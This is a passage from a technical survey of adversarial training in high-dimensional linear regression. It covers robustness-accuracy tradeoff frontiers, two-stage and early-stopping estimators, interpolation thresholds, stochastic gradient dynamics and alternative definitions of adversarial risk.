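| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

With one example for every two coefficients, adversarial training is at its most robust when it returns the zero vector. That might look like a failure of the method, but the frontier shows that no estimator can do better. The zero vector is the most robust choice whenever

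ε_test ≥ √(π/2) · √(V² − B)/√(σ² + V²)

For σ = V = 1, this threshold is 0.89 with unlimited data, 0.68 with two examples per coefficient and 0.41 with half an example. With less data about θ₀, a weaker attack is enough to make ignoring the inputs the better choice.

When there are more examples than coefficients, noise creates the gap. Without noise, B is zero, the two frontiers coincide, and adversarial training can reach them exactly for test budgets up to 0.798.

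### One budget for two jobs

A good estimate must point in nearly the same direction as θ₀ and have the right length. For the estimators on the limited-data frontier, the ridge penalty sets the direction, and its best value depends only on the noise, the signal and the amount of data. The factor k then sets the length according to the attacker's budget, so moving along the frontier changes k but not the direction.

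The only adjustable parameter in adversarial training is its budget. At a budget of 0.5, the estimated vector's direction is close to ideal, with a cosine of 0.761 to θ₀, compared with 0.765 for tuned ridge regression. But the vector is too long, at 0.78 times the length of θ₀, whereas the frontier estimator with the same standard risk is 0.68 times that length.

Raising the adversarial budget shortens the estimated coefficient vector, but it also raises the penalty implicit in adversarial training, which turns the estimate away from θ₀. As the coefficients approach zero, the cosine between the estimate and θ₀ falls to 0.707. This is the cosine for Xᵀy, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels, which does not correct for chance correlations among the inputs.

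If this explanation is right, rescaling should close most of the gap, and it does. Multiplying the coefficients from training at a budget of 0.5 by 0.28 reduces the adversarial risk to about 1.955, which is lower than adversarial training achieves at any budget and only 0.002 above the lowest possible value.

### Two-stage methods

Several papers propose methods that separate estimation from the adjustment for robustness. Xing and colleagues first estimate θ₀ and the input covariance by standard methods, then put these estimates into the formula for the most robust vector. A learner with good reasons to use a particular ordinary estimator can thus keep it and add robustness afterwards.

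In *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing (2023) analysed a version of this method in the proportional limit. The first stage fits ridge regression to the labelled examples. The second stage takes an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs, labels them with the ridge estimate's predictions plus artificial noise of the known variance σ², and runs adversarial training on the result. Because its data are unlimited, this stage returns a shrunken copy of the ridge estimate.

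The limited-data frontier consists of shrunken copies of tuned ridge, so this method can reach all of it. If the first stage uses the penalty that is best for ordinary prediction, varying the second stage's budget produces every shrinkage factor between 1 and 0, by the argument behind Theorem 3.5.

Xing instead keeps the second-stage budget equal to the attacker's budget and tunes the ridge penalty. In simulations with 50 labelled examples, 200 coefficients and little noise, the best penalty was close to zero with no attack, about 1 at an attack budget of 0.3 and about 3 at 0.5. At 0.7 it was too large to fit on the plot. Xing conjectures that the best penalty grows with the attack budget because adversarial risk changes the relative importance of bias and variance.

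The frontier calculation points to a more specific cause. The second stage treats the ridge estimate as the true coefficient vector, so it allows for noise of σ² instead of σ² + B and shrinks too little. A heavier ridge penalty makes up for this but worsens the estimate's direction. With δ = 2, σ = V = 1 and tuned ridge in the first stage, a second-stage budget of 0.5 gives k = 0.39 and an adversarial risk of 1.959. Raising that budget to 0.57 lowers k to 0.294 and the risk to its minimum of 1.953. The very large penalty at an attack budget of 0.7 also fits the calculation, because with Xing's settings the zero vector becomes the most robust choice at a budget of about 0.62, and the ridge estimate approaches the zero vector as its penalty grows.

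The comparison with ordinary adversarial training depends on the amount of data. In another of Xing's simulations, with 100 labelled examples, an attack budget of 0.3 and no ridge penalty, the two-stage method beat adversarial training on the labelled examples when there were many coefficients per example. All the methods had a double-descent peak, and a well-chosen ridge penalty improved the two-stage method more than it improved ordinary regression. Xing also derives a fast cross-validation method that chooses the penalty by adversarial error instead of ordinary error. In the simulations, choosing by adversarial error made almost no difference at a budget of 0.3, but it lowered the adversarial risk by about 3% at 0.5 and 8% at 0.7.

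Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, propose a two-stage estimator that works for any attack norm. They measure error against x·θ₀, without label noise, and their second stage minimises a simpler expression than the adversarial risk. For a Euclidean attacker and inputs of equal variance, it is

(‖θ − θ̂₀‖ + ε_test‖θ‖)²

where θ̂₀ is the first-stage estimate. The expression replaces the constant c in the cross term with 1. It is never below the adversarial risk and never more than 2/(1 + c), or 1.1124, times as large. The resulting estimator has an adversarial risk of at most 1.1124 times the minimum, plus an error that vanishes as the first-stage estimates become exact.

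For inputs of equal variance, this second stage keeps θ̂₀ unchanged when the budget is below 1 and replaces it with the zero vector when the budget is above 1, because the expression being squared is linear in k along the vectors kθ̂₀. At a budget of exactly 1, θ₀ and the zero vector both have an adversarial risk 1.1124 times that of ½θ₀, so the constant can't be improved.

The guarantee is weak in the proportional limit, where the first-stage error doesn't vanish. It also doesn't account for label noise. Suppose one judges the predictions against noisy labels, with δ = 2, σ = V = 1, a test budget of 0.5 and tuned ridge in the first stage. The method then keeps k = 1 and has an adversarial risk of 2.287, which is 17% above the lowest possible value.

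### Stopping gradient descent early

Ordinary gradient descent can also produce robust predictors if it stops at the right moment. Scetbon and Dohmatob start it from the zero vector and run it on the ordinary squared error with unlimited data and very small steps. When all inputs have variance 1, the coefficients at time t are

(1 − exp(−t)) · θ₀

They grow from zero towards θ₀ without changing direction, so they pass through kθ₀ for every k between 0 and 1. Stopping at the best time therefore gives exactly the lowest adversarial risk, whatever the attacker's budget. The authors prove this for the noise-free error, but the path is the same with noisy labels, so it passes through every point of the unlimited-data frontier in that case too.

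With unequal variances, the path no longer contains the optimum, but Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the best stopping time has an adversarial risk of at most 1.6862 times the minimum. Their proof compares early stopping with ridge regression, which Xing and colleagues had shown gives the most robust vector for some penalty. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, gradient descent recovers a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the true coefficient after time t, and ridge regression with penalty 1/t recovers ts/(1 + ts). The first fraction is always at least as large as the second, so early stopping has no larger an error on unattacked inputs. It is also at most 1.2985 times as large, so the coefficient vector is at most 1.2985 times as long as the ridge vector. This extra length raises the adversarial risk no more than a 1.2985 times larger attack budget would, and enlarging the budget by some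 factor multiplies the risk by at most the square of that factor, which here is 1.6862.

Early stopping is exactly optimal when the budget is so small that θ₀ itself is the most robust vector, or so large that the zero vector is. For budgets in between, the paper's two-dimensional simulations showed no visible difference from the optimum, so the constant is probably loose.

Rescaling θ₀ has no such guarantee when the variances are unequal. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a problem in which the variances decay as a power law, the coefficients are random and the attack budget is 1/√p. As p grows, the lowest achievable adversarial risk tends to zero, but the adversarial risk of the best multiple of θ₀ does not. Early stopping does better because it learns the low-variance directions last, and large coefficients in those directions help the attacker more than they improve accuracy.

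These results assume unlimited data. With n examples, gradient descent on the training error moves toward the least-squares solution, along a path that depends on the random training inputs as well as on θ₀.

### Minimax rates and sparse coefficients

Xing and colleagues approach the question of optimality through minimax rates. A minimax rate says how fast the worst-case error of the best possible estimator shrinks as data accumulate, ignoring constant factors. Their target is θ*, the vector with the lowest noise-free adversarial risk, and they allow an unknown input covariance. If R is an upper limit on ‖θ₀‖ and σ₀² is the noise variance, then the expected squared distance from θ* is at least of the order of the larger of

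pσ₀²/n and pR²/n

The two-stage estimator achieves this rate when its first stage uses least squares, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

The term with R remains even when the labels contain no noise. Ordinary regression can then recover θ₀ exactly from p examples, but θ* also depends on the input covariance, which the learner has to estimate. Adding n₁ unlabelled inputs improves this estimate and reduces the term with R to pR²/(n + n₁). The term disappears in the model where the inputs have known, equal variance, because there is no covariance to estimate.

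These rates don't show whether adversarial training is optimal at a fixed sample ratio. The theorems assume that p/n tends to zero, and the rates ignore constant factors, so they can't distinguish an adversarial risk of 1.97 from one of 1.95.

Xing and colleagues show that if θ₀ is sparse, meaning that only s of its p entries are nonzero, a learner who knows this can reduce the noise term from pσ₀²/n to about sσ₀² log(p/s)/n. To reach this faster rate, they use a first stage based on the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero. They also assume that distant inputs are only weakly correlated, which makes the covariance easier to estimate.

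The choice of first stage made a large difference in a simulation with 200 examples, a known covariance, and 300 coefficients, ten of them nonzero. At an attack budget of 1, the two-stage method had an adversarial risk of 0.99 with the LASSO and 2.71 with least squares, compared with 0.78 for the best possible coefficient vector. A first stage that predicts well on ordinary data isn't always the better choice, though. With 300 examples and 50 coefficients, all nonzero, the LASSO gave the lower adversarial risk at a budget of 0.5, but least squares gave a slightly lower risk at 0.8 and 0.9.

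Adversarial training against a Euclidean attacker can also fall well short of the best method when θ₀ is sparse, because it does no better on a sparse θ₀ than on a dense one of the same length. The limited-data frontier doesn't account for sparsity either. It describes what is possible when θ₀ may point in any direction, so an estimator that exploits sparsity can go below it. By contrast, *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) shows that adversarial training is statistically optimal in high dimension when the attacker may change every input by up to a fixed amount.

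## Results at finite sample size and along the training path

The limiting formulas describe the exact minimiser of the training loss as n and p tend to infinity. In practice, the training set is finite, and an algorithm run for a limited time only approximates the minimiser. Two lines of work address these points without using the min-max theorem.

### An exact fit below a threshold

When there are more coefficients than examples, many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly. The shortest of them is the minimum-norm interpolator, θ̄. Ridge regression approaches θ̄ as its penalty tends to zero but differs from it at every positive penalty. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) first pointed out, in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, that adversarial training returns exactly θ̄ for a range of budgets.

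A training set with one example shows how this can happen. Suppose x has length 1 and label 1. The best coefficient vector is a multiple hx, with training loss (|1 − h| + εh)². Between h = 0 and h = 1, the expression in brackets changes at the constant rate ε − 1. If the budget ε is below 1, the loss falls until h = 1, which fits the example perfectly. If ε is above 1, the loss is lowest at h = 0.

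With more examples, the range of budgets depends on a second optimisation problem, the dual of finding the shortest fit. It attaches a multiplier μᵢ to each training example and maximises μ·y over all vectors μ for which Xᵀμ has length at most 1. For any θ that fits the data, μ·y = (Xᵀμ)·θ, which is at most ‖θ‖. So the maximum can't exceed the length of the shortest fit. In fact the two are equal, and at the solution μ̂ the vector Xᵀμ̂ points along θ̄:

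Xᵀμ̂ = θ̄/‖θ̄‖

μ̂ = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y/‖θ̄‖

In their 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, if the n training inputs are linearly independent, θ̄ minimises the adversarial training loss exactly when

ε ≤ ε̄ = 1/(n · max|μ̂ᵢ|)

The proof checks the slope of the loss at θ̄. Every residual is zero there, so each example's loss has a kink, and its slope can be any vector of the form

2ε‖θ̄‖ · (ρᵢxᵢ + εθ̄/‖θ̄‖)

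with ρᵢ between −1 and 1. Averaging over the examples and substituting Xᵀμ̂ for θ̄/‖θ̄‖ gives 2ε‖θ̄‖ · Xᵀ(ρ/n + εμ̂). Because the loss is convex, θ̄ is a minimiser if and only if some permitted ρ makes this zero. The only candidate is ρ = −nεμ̂, and its entries stay between −1 and 1 precisely when ε is at most ε̄. The example with the largest multiplier therefore determines where the exact fit ends.

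The threshold can be very small when two similar inputs have different labels. Take the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1.1, 0) with labels 1 and −1. The shortest fit θ̄ is (21, −20, 0), which has length 29, and (XXᵀ)⁻¹y is (431, −410). The threshold is therefore 29/(2 × 431), or about 0.034. Comparing training losses confirms the order of magnitude, since the zero vector has a loss of 1 and θ̄ has a loss of 841ε², which exceeds 1 once ε passes about 0.0345.

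This example also disproves an explicit bound in the 2022 preprint, under which training interpolates whenever the budget is below the smallest nonzero absolute value of an entry of X. That value is 1 here, but at a budget of 0.5 the interpolator has a loss of 210, while the zero vector has a loss of 1. The exact condition of 2023 replaces the bound. The preprint's conclusion that a positive threshold always exists is correct.

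### Experiments on the threshold

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the condition on Gaussian data with 60 examples and 200 features. As they reduced the budget, the training error of adversarial training dropped steeply to zero at the predicted threshold, while that of ridge regression declined gradually. They saw the same in their other experiments, including the one on wheat genetics. The coefficients jump only in the one-example case, although they describe the transition as abrupt. With several examples in general position, the minimiser is unique and changes continuously with the budget, so the training error rises continuously from zero once the budget passes ε̄.

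They also held the number of examples at 60 and added features. In every data set, the threshold grew relative to the average length of the inputs. With random Fourier features (random cosine transformations of the original inputs), the threshold seemed to shrink, but the inputs shrank faster. The 2022 preprint contains the reverse experiment, with 100 examples and a fixed budget. Training error fell sharply to zero once there were enough features, as expected if adding features raises the threshold past the budget.

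The length of the interpolator's coefficient vector, ‖θ̄‖, limits the damage from an attack. A higher threshold ε̄ suggests that the interpolator is more robust, since it is then the solution of training against a stronger attacker, and Ribeiro and colleagues support this reading with a bound. The root of the mean squared error under attack exceeds the root of the ordinary error by at most ε_test/ε̄ times the root of the training loss at budget ε̄. But that training loss is ε̄²‖θ̄‖², so the threshold cancels and the bound is ε_test‖θ̄‖. With σ = V = 1, one example for every two coefficients and a test budget of 0.5, the bound on the gap is 0.61 after division by √p, and the actual gap is 0.52.

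### How the threshold depends on the number of examples

The theorem seems to conflict with the limiting equations, in which the model leaves errors on some training examples at every positive budget. The two are consistent if the threshold ε̄ tends to zero as n and p grow together. The 2023 paper gives general bounds on ε̄ based on the largest and smallest singular values of X, but they are too wide to show whether it does. For Gaussian data with 100 examples and 200 coefficients, they place the threshold between about 0.04 and 3.4.

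A calculation for Gaussian data gives a sharper answer. Let Rᵢ be the residual on example i when the shortest fit uses only the other examples, and let dᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the span of the other inputs. A standard identity for least squares says that entry i of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y equals Rᵢ/dᵢ². The threshold is therefore the smallest value, over all examples, of

‖θ̄‖dᵢ²/(n|Rᵢ|)

An exact fit is hardest to maintain on an example that the rest of the data predict badly, or whose input is close to a combination of the others. In high dimension dᵢ² is close to p − n for every example, so the differences come mainly from Rᵢ, which behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation ω√p. Writing s√p for the length of θ̄ as before,

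ε̄ ≈ C/max|zᵢ|, with C = (1 − δ)s/(δω)

where z₁ to zₙ behave like independent standard normal draws. (The draws are not exactly independent. But rotating the list of examples leaves the distribution of Gaussian data unchanged, so the vector (XXᵀ)⁻¹y has a uniformly random direction, and the largest entry of such a vector behaves as if the entries were independent.)

The largest of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n), so at a fixed sample ratio the threshold does tend to zero, but extremely slowly. For σ = V = 1 and δ = 0.5, C is 0.775 and the typical thresholds are:

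| Training examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ε̄ | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The same constant appears in the limiting equations, which imply that at a small budget the model fails to fit an example exactly when |zᵢ| is above C/ε. At a budget of 0.25, this happens to about 0.2% of examples. A training set of 100 will usually contain no such example, so the fit is exact, while a training set of a million will contain about 2,000. The flat stretch at finite n is the range of budgets for which the expected number of these examples is below about one.

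The flat stretch exists at finite sample size but disappears in the limit, where the curve is still almost flat over the same range. The share of examples with errors and the change in either risk are both roughly of order exp(−C²/(2ε²)), which shrinks faster than any power of ε as ε → 0. This is why the standard risk was still 2.50 to two decimal places at a budget of 0.25.

The constant C also explains the experiments with added features. It tends to zero as δ approaches 1, and for small δ it is close to √(p/n), regardless of the signal and noise. With 60 examples, adding features therefore raises the ratio of the Gaussian threshold to the length of the inputs, but the ratio levels off at about 5%.

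### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Because the loss is convex, a suitable descent method with decreasing step sizes is guaranteed to reach the minimiser on a fixed training set. Sabelli studies stochastic gradient descent with a new example at every step, much like a single pass through a very large data set. The algorithm never revisits an example, so it can't memorise one, and its result is naturally compared with the unlimited-data minimiser rather than the solution for a particular training set.

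At each step, the algorithm draws an example, finds the worst attack on it and moves the coefficients against the gradient of half the attacked squared error. With learning rate η, the update is

θ ← θ + (η/p) · (|r| + ε‖θ‖) · (sign(r)x − εθ/‖θ‖)

where r is the residual before the attack. The first part of the last bracket moves the prediction towards the label, and the second shortens the coefficient vector.

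In high dimension, the random training steps have a nearly deterministic combined effect on the risks. Let t be the number of steps divided by p, so that t counts the examples used per coefficient, as δ does for a fixed training set. Sabelli proves that, over any fixed span of t, quantities such as the adversarial risk stay close to the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations. For any ε > 0, the gap is at most a constant times p^(−1/2+ε), except with a probability that becomes negligible as p grows. The theorem allows inputs with unequal variances and also covers some classification problems. It requires θ to stay away from zero and the ordinary risk to stay positive, because the loss isn't smooth where either is zero.

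For inputs with equal variances, two quantities are enough. Let m be the limit of θ·θ₀/p, which measures the overlap with the truth, and let s² be the limit of ‖θ‖²/p. The current standard risk is ω² = σ² + V² − 2m + s², and the equations are

dm/dt = η[aV² − (a + λ)m]

ds²/dt = 2η[am − (a + λ)s²] + η²AR

a = 1 + cεq

λ = ε² + cε/q

with q = s/ω and with AR taken at the training budget. The terms with a single factor of η describe the average step. The term η²AR comes from the randomness of single steps, which lengthens θ even when the average step is zero. In Sabelli's simulations, which used unequal variances, noise-free labels and 30 runs for each dimension, the spread of the runs around the predicted curve narrowed as the dimension grew.

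### Least squares with a moving step size and penalty

The average step is the same as for ordinary least squares with learning rate ηa and ridge penalty λ/a. Here a is the response and λ is the self-set ridge penalty, both taken at their unlimited-data values for the current coefficients. The budget affects the average step only through a and λ, which depend on the path only through q, the ratio of coefficient length to root risk.

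As the coefficient vector gets longer relative to the error, q grows, and training takes larger steps with a weaker penalty. The steps are close to their nominal size when q is small. With a budget of 0.5, for example, the penalty is 0.93 at q = 0.47 and 0.46 at q = 1. The most robust vector has q = 0.47 when σ = V = 1.

The match with ridge regression is approximate because the random parts of the steps differ. The adversarial gradient contains the sign of the residual, and a multiple of the residual can account for only 2/π of the sign's variance. The adversarial steps therefore have extra variance proportional to (1 − 2/π)ε²s². Sabelli proves that over a fixed time span this changes the risk and the squared length by at most a constant times ε², provided both stay within fixed positive bounds. In simulations with 800 coefficients, the two paths were very similar.

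### Where a constant learning rate ends up

Setting both derivatives to zero gives the end point of training with a constant learning rate. The overlap settles at m = kV² with k = a/(a + λ), and the squared length settles at

s² = k²V² + ηAR/(2(a + λ))

The first term comes from kθ₀, the ridge solution with penalty λ/a. The second is a random error that does not decay to zero. At a positive learning rate, the coefficient vector therefore keeps fluctuating around the ridge solution. Sabelli's description of the limiting coefficients as the ridge solution is right for their average in any fixed direction, but not for the whole vector.

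Because a, λ and AR all depend on q, the end point is a fixed point that one has to find numerically. Sabelli gives the equation for general variances, and shows that it has one admissible solution under a condition that, for equal variances of 1, allows any budget up to about 109. The result assumes that q converges. The support for this assumption is numerical and comes from noise-free simulations. The printed fixed-point formula also leaves out the label noise, although the equations behind it include the noise. Restoring it gives, for σ = V = 1 and training and test budgets of 0.5:

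| Learning rate η | k | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tending to 0 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.59 |

With very small steps, the algorithm reaches the most robust linear predictor. At a learning rate of 0.1, the adversarial risk is about 5% above the minimum, and at a rate of 1 it is far above 2.00, the risk of the zero vector. The random error also weakens the shrinkage because it lengthens θ, which raises q and lowers the penalty.

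Training with a smaller learning rate η takes more data. Near the optimum in this example, the remaining distance along θ₀ falls by a factor of e for about every 0.95/η examples per coefficient, or about 9.5 when η = 0.1.

For noise-free labels and equal variances, the small-step limit has an explicit penalty between the two thresholds √(2/π) and √(π/2):

λ/a = (ε² − cε)/(1 − cε)

This gives the same shrinkage factor as the unlimited-data calculation. The results outside the two thresholds agree as well.

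### Why no constant rate gives steady progress

Let θ* be the most robust vector. For equal variances, the squared distance ‖θ − θ*‖²/p changes at the rate

−2η[(a + λ)θ − aθ₀]·(θ − θ*)/p + η²AR

The first term is the progress from the average step, and the second is the random error that each step adds. The distance shrinks only if η is below the value at which the two terms cancel. As θ approaches θ*, the progress term tends to zero but AR does not, so the largest safe learning rate also tends to zero, and any constant rate eventually becomes too large. Sabelli proves this for general variances.

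Ordinary least squares has the same difficulty when labels are noisy, because the residuals at θ₀ don't vanish. Without noise, its gradient on every example shrinks as θ approaches θ₀, and for inputs of variance 1 any constant learning rate below 2 brings steady progress. Adversarial training has the difficulty even without noise, because the kink in the loss lets a tiny residual produce a full-size gradient near θ₀. The coefficients then jump back and forth around the optimum.

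The equations determine how far the coefficients stay from θ₀. With V = 1, no noise and a budget of 0.5, they settle at a distance of about 0.5η√p when the learning rate η is small. At η = 0.1, the adversarial risk is 0.276 instead of the optimal 0.250.

The learning rate therefore has to fall during training. Sabelli analyses two ideal schedules. The Polyak step size reduces the distance to θ* as fast as possible, and exact line search does the same for the adversarial risk. Both require knowledge a learner doesn't have, such as θ₀. In noise-free simulations with 800 coefficients, the two schedules performed similarly when the input variances were nearly equal. When the variances were very unequal and the budget was small, line search could take much smaller steps than the Polyak rule. Larger budgets reduced this difference because the ridge penalty makes the directions more alike.

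A simpler schedule, with a rate that decreases like 1/t, also removes the floor. If η = 1/((a + λ)t), the random error perpendicular to θ₀ falls like AR/((a + λ)²t), which is 0.33/t for σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5. Full adversarial training on a fixed data set has the same leading random error when its sample ratio δ is large and equal to t. The error along θ₀ falls slightly more slowly under this schedule. A somewhat larger rate corrects this but adds a little noise. With plenty of data, a single pass with a well-chosen schedule therefore performs nearly as well as fitting all the examples at once.

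## What changes when the attacker is defined differently

The frontier described so far assumes that the attacker sees each example and can move its input by at most ε_test, and that the error is measured against the original label. Each of these assumptions can change while the inputs stay Gaussian, the predictors linear and the distance Euclidean.

### Labels that move with the input

Suppose the label changes along with the input. An attack u then turns x into x + u and y into (x + u)·θ₀ + w, with the noise w unchanged. The residual becomes r − u·(θ − θ₀), so the attacker exploits the error in the coefficients instead of their length. The worst squared error is

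(|r| + ε_test‖θ − θ₀‖)²

Because ‖θ − θ₀‖²/p equals SR − σ² in the proportional limit, averaging gives

AR = SR + ε_test²(SR − σ²) + 2c · ε_test · √(SR − σ²) · √SR

The right-hand side depends on θ only through SR, and it increases with SR. The true coefficients θ₀ therefore minimise both risks, and the tradeoff disappears at every budget and noise level. It also disappears with limited data, since the estimator with the lowest standard risk also has the lowest adversarial risk.

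For σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, the two conventions rank the same vectors differently:

| Coefficients | SR | AR, fixed label | AR, moving label |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| ½θ₀ | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.38 |

The attacker can now raise the risk of the zero vector by moving the label away from its prediction, which stays at zero. The risk of ½θ₀ is the same in both columns because ½θ₀ is equally far from θ₀ and zero.

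Ordinary adversarial training, which keeps labels fixed, is still useful as a regulariser. With two examples per coefficient, least squares has a moving-label risk of 3.38, and training at a budget of 0.5 lowers it to 2.14. The best training budget is now about 0.52 whatever the test budget, and it is the one that minimises standard risk.

Training directly on labels that change with the perturbed input would require knowing θ₀. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, avoids this by first estimating the regression function, for instance by averaging the labels of nearby examples. He then trains a neural network against attacks, using the estimate at each perturbed point as the label. If the true function is continuous and the first estimator is suitable, the network's largest error over the input range tends to zero as data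 accumulate. Imaizumi also proves that without this correction, the error on some problems stays above a fixed constant with probability at least one half, however many examples there are.

The linear model has the same bias. When labels are noisy, training at a fixed positive budget converges to a shrunken copy of θ₀. But the two-stage correction doesn't help if the first stage is also linear. With θ̂₀ as the first-stage estimate, the second-stage loss on each example is (|x·(θ − θ̂₀)| + ε‖θ − θ̂₀‖)², which is zero at θ = θ̂₀, so the second stage returns the first-stage estimate.

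### Which convention suits which problem

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) names the competing definitions for classifiers. The "corrupted instance" definition compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the original label, and the "error region" definition compares it with the true label at the perturbed input. The "prediction change" definition compares it with the prediction at the original input, regardless of the true label.

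In linear regression, the largest squared change an attacker can cause in the prediction is ε_test²‖θ‖², which is smallest when θ = 0. Every kθ₀ with k between 0 and 1 lies on the frontier between this quantity and standard risk, regardless of the noise or budget. Defining the attack by the change in prediction therefore creates a tradeoff even where the original definition has none.

A fixed label suits errors in measurement. If somebody tampers with the rain gauge that supplies a crop-yield model, the crop is unaffected, so the forecast should still match the original yield. Javanmard and colleagues define adversarial risk with a fixed label. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) describes attacks that leave the output unchanged as common in prediction, although its framework also allows attacks on the output. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*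 (2019) adopts the fixed-label definition because labels for perturbed inputs are usually unavailable.

A moving label is appropriate when the input really changes. If more rain falls, the crop yield changes, and a good forecast should change with it. Using θ₀ to recompute the yield assumes that the relationship between rain and yield still holds after the change, which a correlation in past data does not guarantee.

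Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, object to penalising a classifier for changing its answer when the true class has changed. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, assigns the same class before and after it. If the reference is the best possible classifier and the learner may choose any function, they prove that minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary and adversarial error rates gives a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. Under the usual definition, their proof also requires that the true class almost never changes within the attacker's reach.

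In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) make the related objection that, under the fixed-label definition, the true distribution of labels is generally not the most robust model of itself, which they regard as a paradox. They propose comparing the prediction with the truth at the perturbed point. For any error measure that obeys the triangle inequality, they show that the errors under the two definitions differ by at most a constant that measures how far the truth can move within the budget. This lets them train on fixed labels even though they want to control the moving-label error.

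In noise-free linear regression with absolute error, that constant is ε_test‖θ₀‖. At a budget of 0.5 it is half the standard deviation of x·θ₀, so the choice of convention matters a great deal. A small change to a photograph may leave its class intact, but in the linear model any movement along θ₀ changes the expected label. The fixed-label frontier describes robustness to corrupted measurements and should not be used as an approximation for real changes in the inputs.

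### Attacks that leave the truth unchanged

One can also keep the label fixed and forbid perturbations that change x·θ₀. This is close to what Suggala and colleagues require for classifiers. Perturbations must then be orthogonal to θ₀, so the attacker can exploit only θ⊥, the component of θ orthogonal to θ₀. The worst squared error becomes (|r| + ε_test‖θ⊥‖)².

A multiple of θ₀ has no part at right angles to θ₀, so these attacks cannot affect it. With unlimited data, θ₀ again minimises both risks. But an estimate from limited data always contains some error at right angles to θ₀. This error raises the adversarial risk more than an error in length does, so a tradeoff returns.

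*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* contains an exact limiting formula for the adversarial risk of ridge regression under this attack. Even with noise-free labels and more coefficients than examples, a positive ridge penalty lowers the adversarial risk. The penalty reduces the error orthogonal to θ₀ faster than it increases the error along θ₀.

Shrinking the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data perfectly shows the same effect. With V = 1, no noise, one example for every two coefficients and a budget of 0.4, reducing the vector's length by a quarter lowers the adversarial risk from 0.766 to 0.728 and raises the standard risk from 0.500 to 0.531. The original attack produces no tradeoff at this budget with unlimited data, so this tradeoff comes entirely from estimation error.

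An attack with budget ε_test at right angles to θ₀ does as much damage as an unrestricted attack with the smaller budget ε_test‖θ⊥‖/‖θ‖. The ratio ‖θ⊥‖/‖θ‖ depends on the model. For tuned ridge regression with two examples per coefficient and σ = V = 1, it is 0.64, so a restricted attack with budget 0.5 does as much damage as an unrestricted one with budget 0.32. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* proves the corresponding equality for noise-free linear classifiers.

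Training against these attacks would require knowing the direction of θ₀. A learner that doesn't know which transformations preserve the label has to infer them from the same limited data it uses to estimate θ₀. The problem is easier when those transformations are known. For that case, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proposes robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs to make predictions stable under the transformations while preserving an ordinary estimator's accuracy. In the paper's linear-regression setting, the resulting robust error is no higher than the ordinary estimator's error on unperturbed inputs.

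### Attacks on the whole distribution

The original attacker has the same budget for every example, while a distributional attacker has one budget for the whole population and may move some inputs further than others. This budget limits the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The order of the distance determines how the individual movements combine. At order 2, the budget limits the root mean square of these movements, while at order infinity it limits each movement separately.

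Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) solve the order-2 problem for linear regression in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. They let the attacker move inputs but not labels. Their formula, divided by p to match the units used here, is

AR = (√SR + ε_test‖θ‖/√p)²

The original proof uses a dual optimisation problem, but a shorter argument also works. If the attacker moves an input by a distance t in the most harmful direction, the model's squared error on that input becomes (|r| + t‖θ‖)². The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, with equality when t is proportional to |r|. The attacker therefore uses most of the budget on examples that the model already predicts badly.

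Expanding the square gives the original formula for AR with the constant c = √(2/π) replaced by 1. The original attacker has the same budget for every example, so the cross term contains the mean absolute residual, which is 0.798 times the root mean square. Letting the attacker redistribute this budget across examples raises the adversarial risk by a factor of at most 2/(1 + c), or 1.1124. Scetbon and Dohmatob's simplified risk, whose guarantee has the same factor, is the exact order-2 risk for noise-free labels.

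The frontier still consists of shrunken copies of θ₀, but the most robust one now has an explicit formula. Setting the derivative of √AR to zero gives

k* = 1 − ε_test · σ/(V√(1 − ε_test²))

for budgets below V/√(σ² + V²). At that budget k* reaches zero, and it stays there for larger ones. The threshold is c times the original, so for σ = V = 1 it falls from 0.886 to 0.707. Here is the comparison at several budgets:

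| Test budget | k*, original | k*, order 2 | Lowest AR, original | Lowest AR, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 1.081 | 1.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.742 | 1.405 | 1.484 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.423 | 1.758 | 1.866 |
| 0.75 | 0.195 | 0 | 1.969 | 2.000 |

Without noise, the two thresholds that Xing and colleagues found, 0.798 and 1.253, both become 1, so the most robust vector switches directly from θ₀ to the zero vector. At exactly 1, every kθ₀ with k between 0 and 1 has the same adversarial risk. The gradual shrinkage between the original thresholds therefore depends on the attacker having a separate budget for each example.

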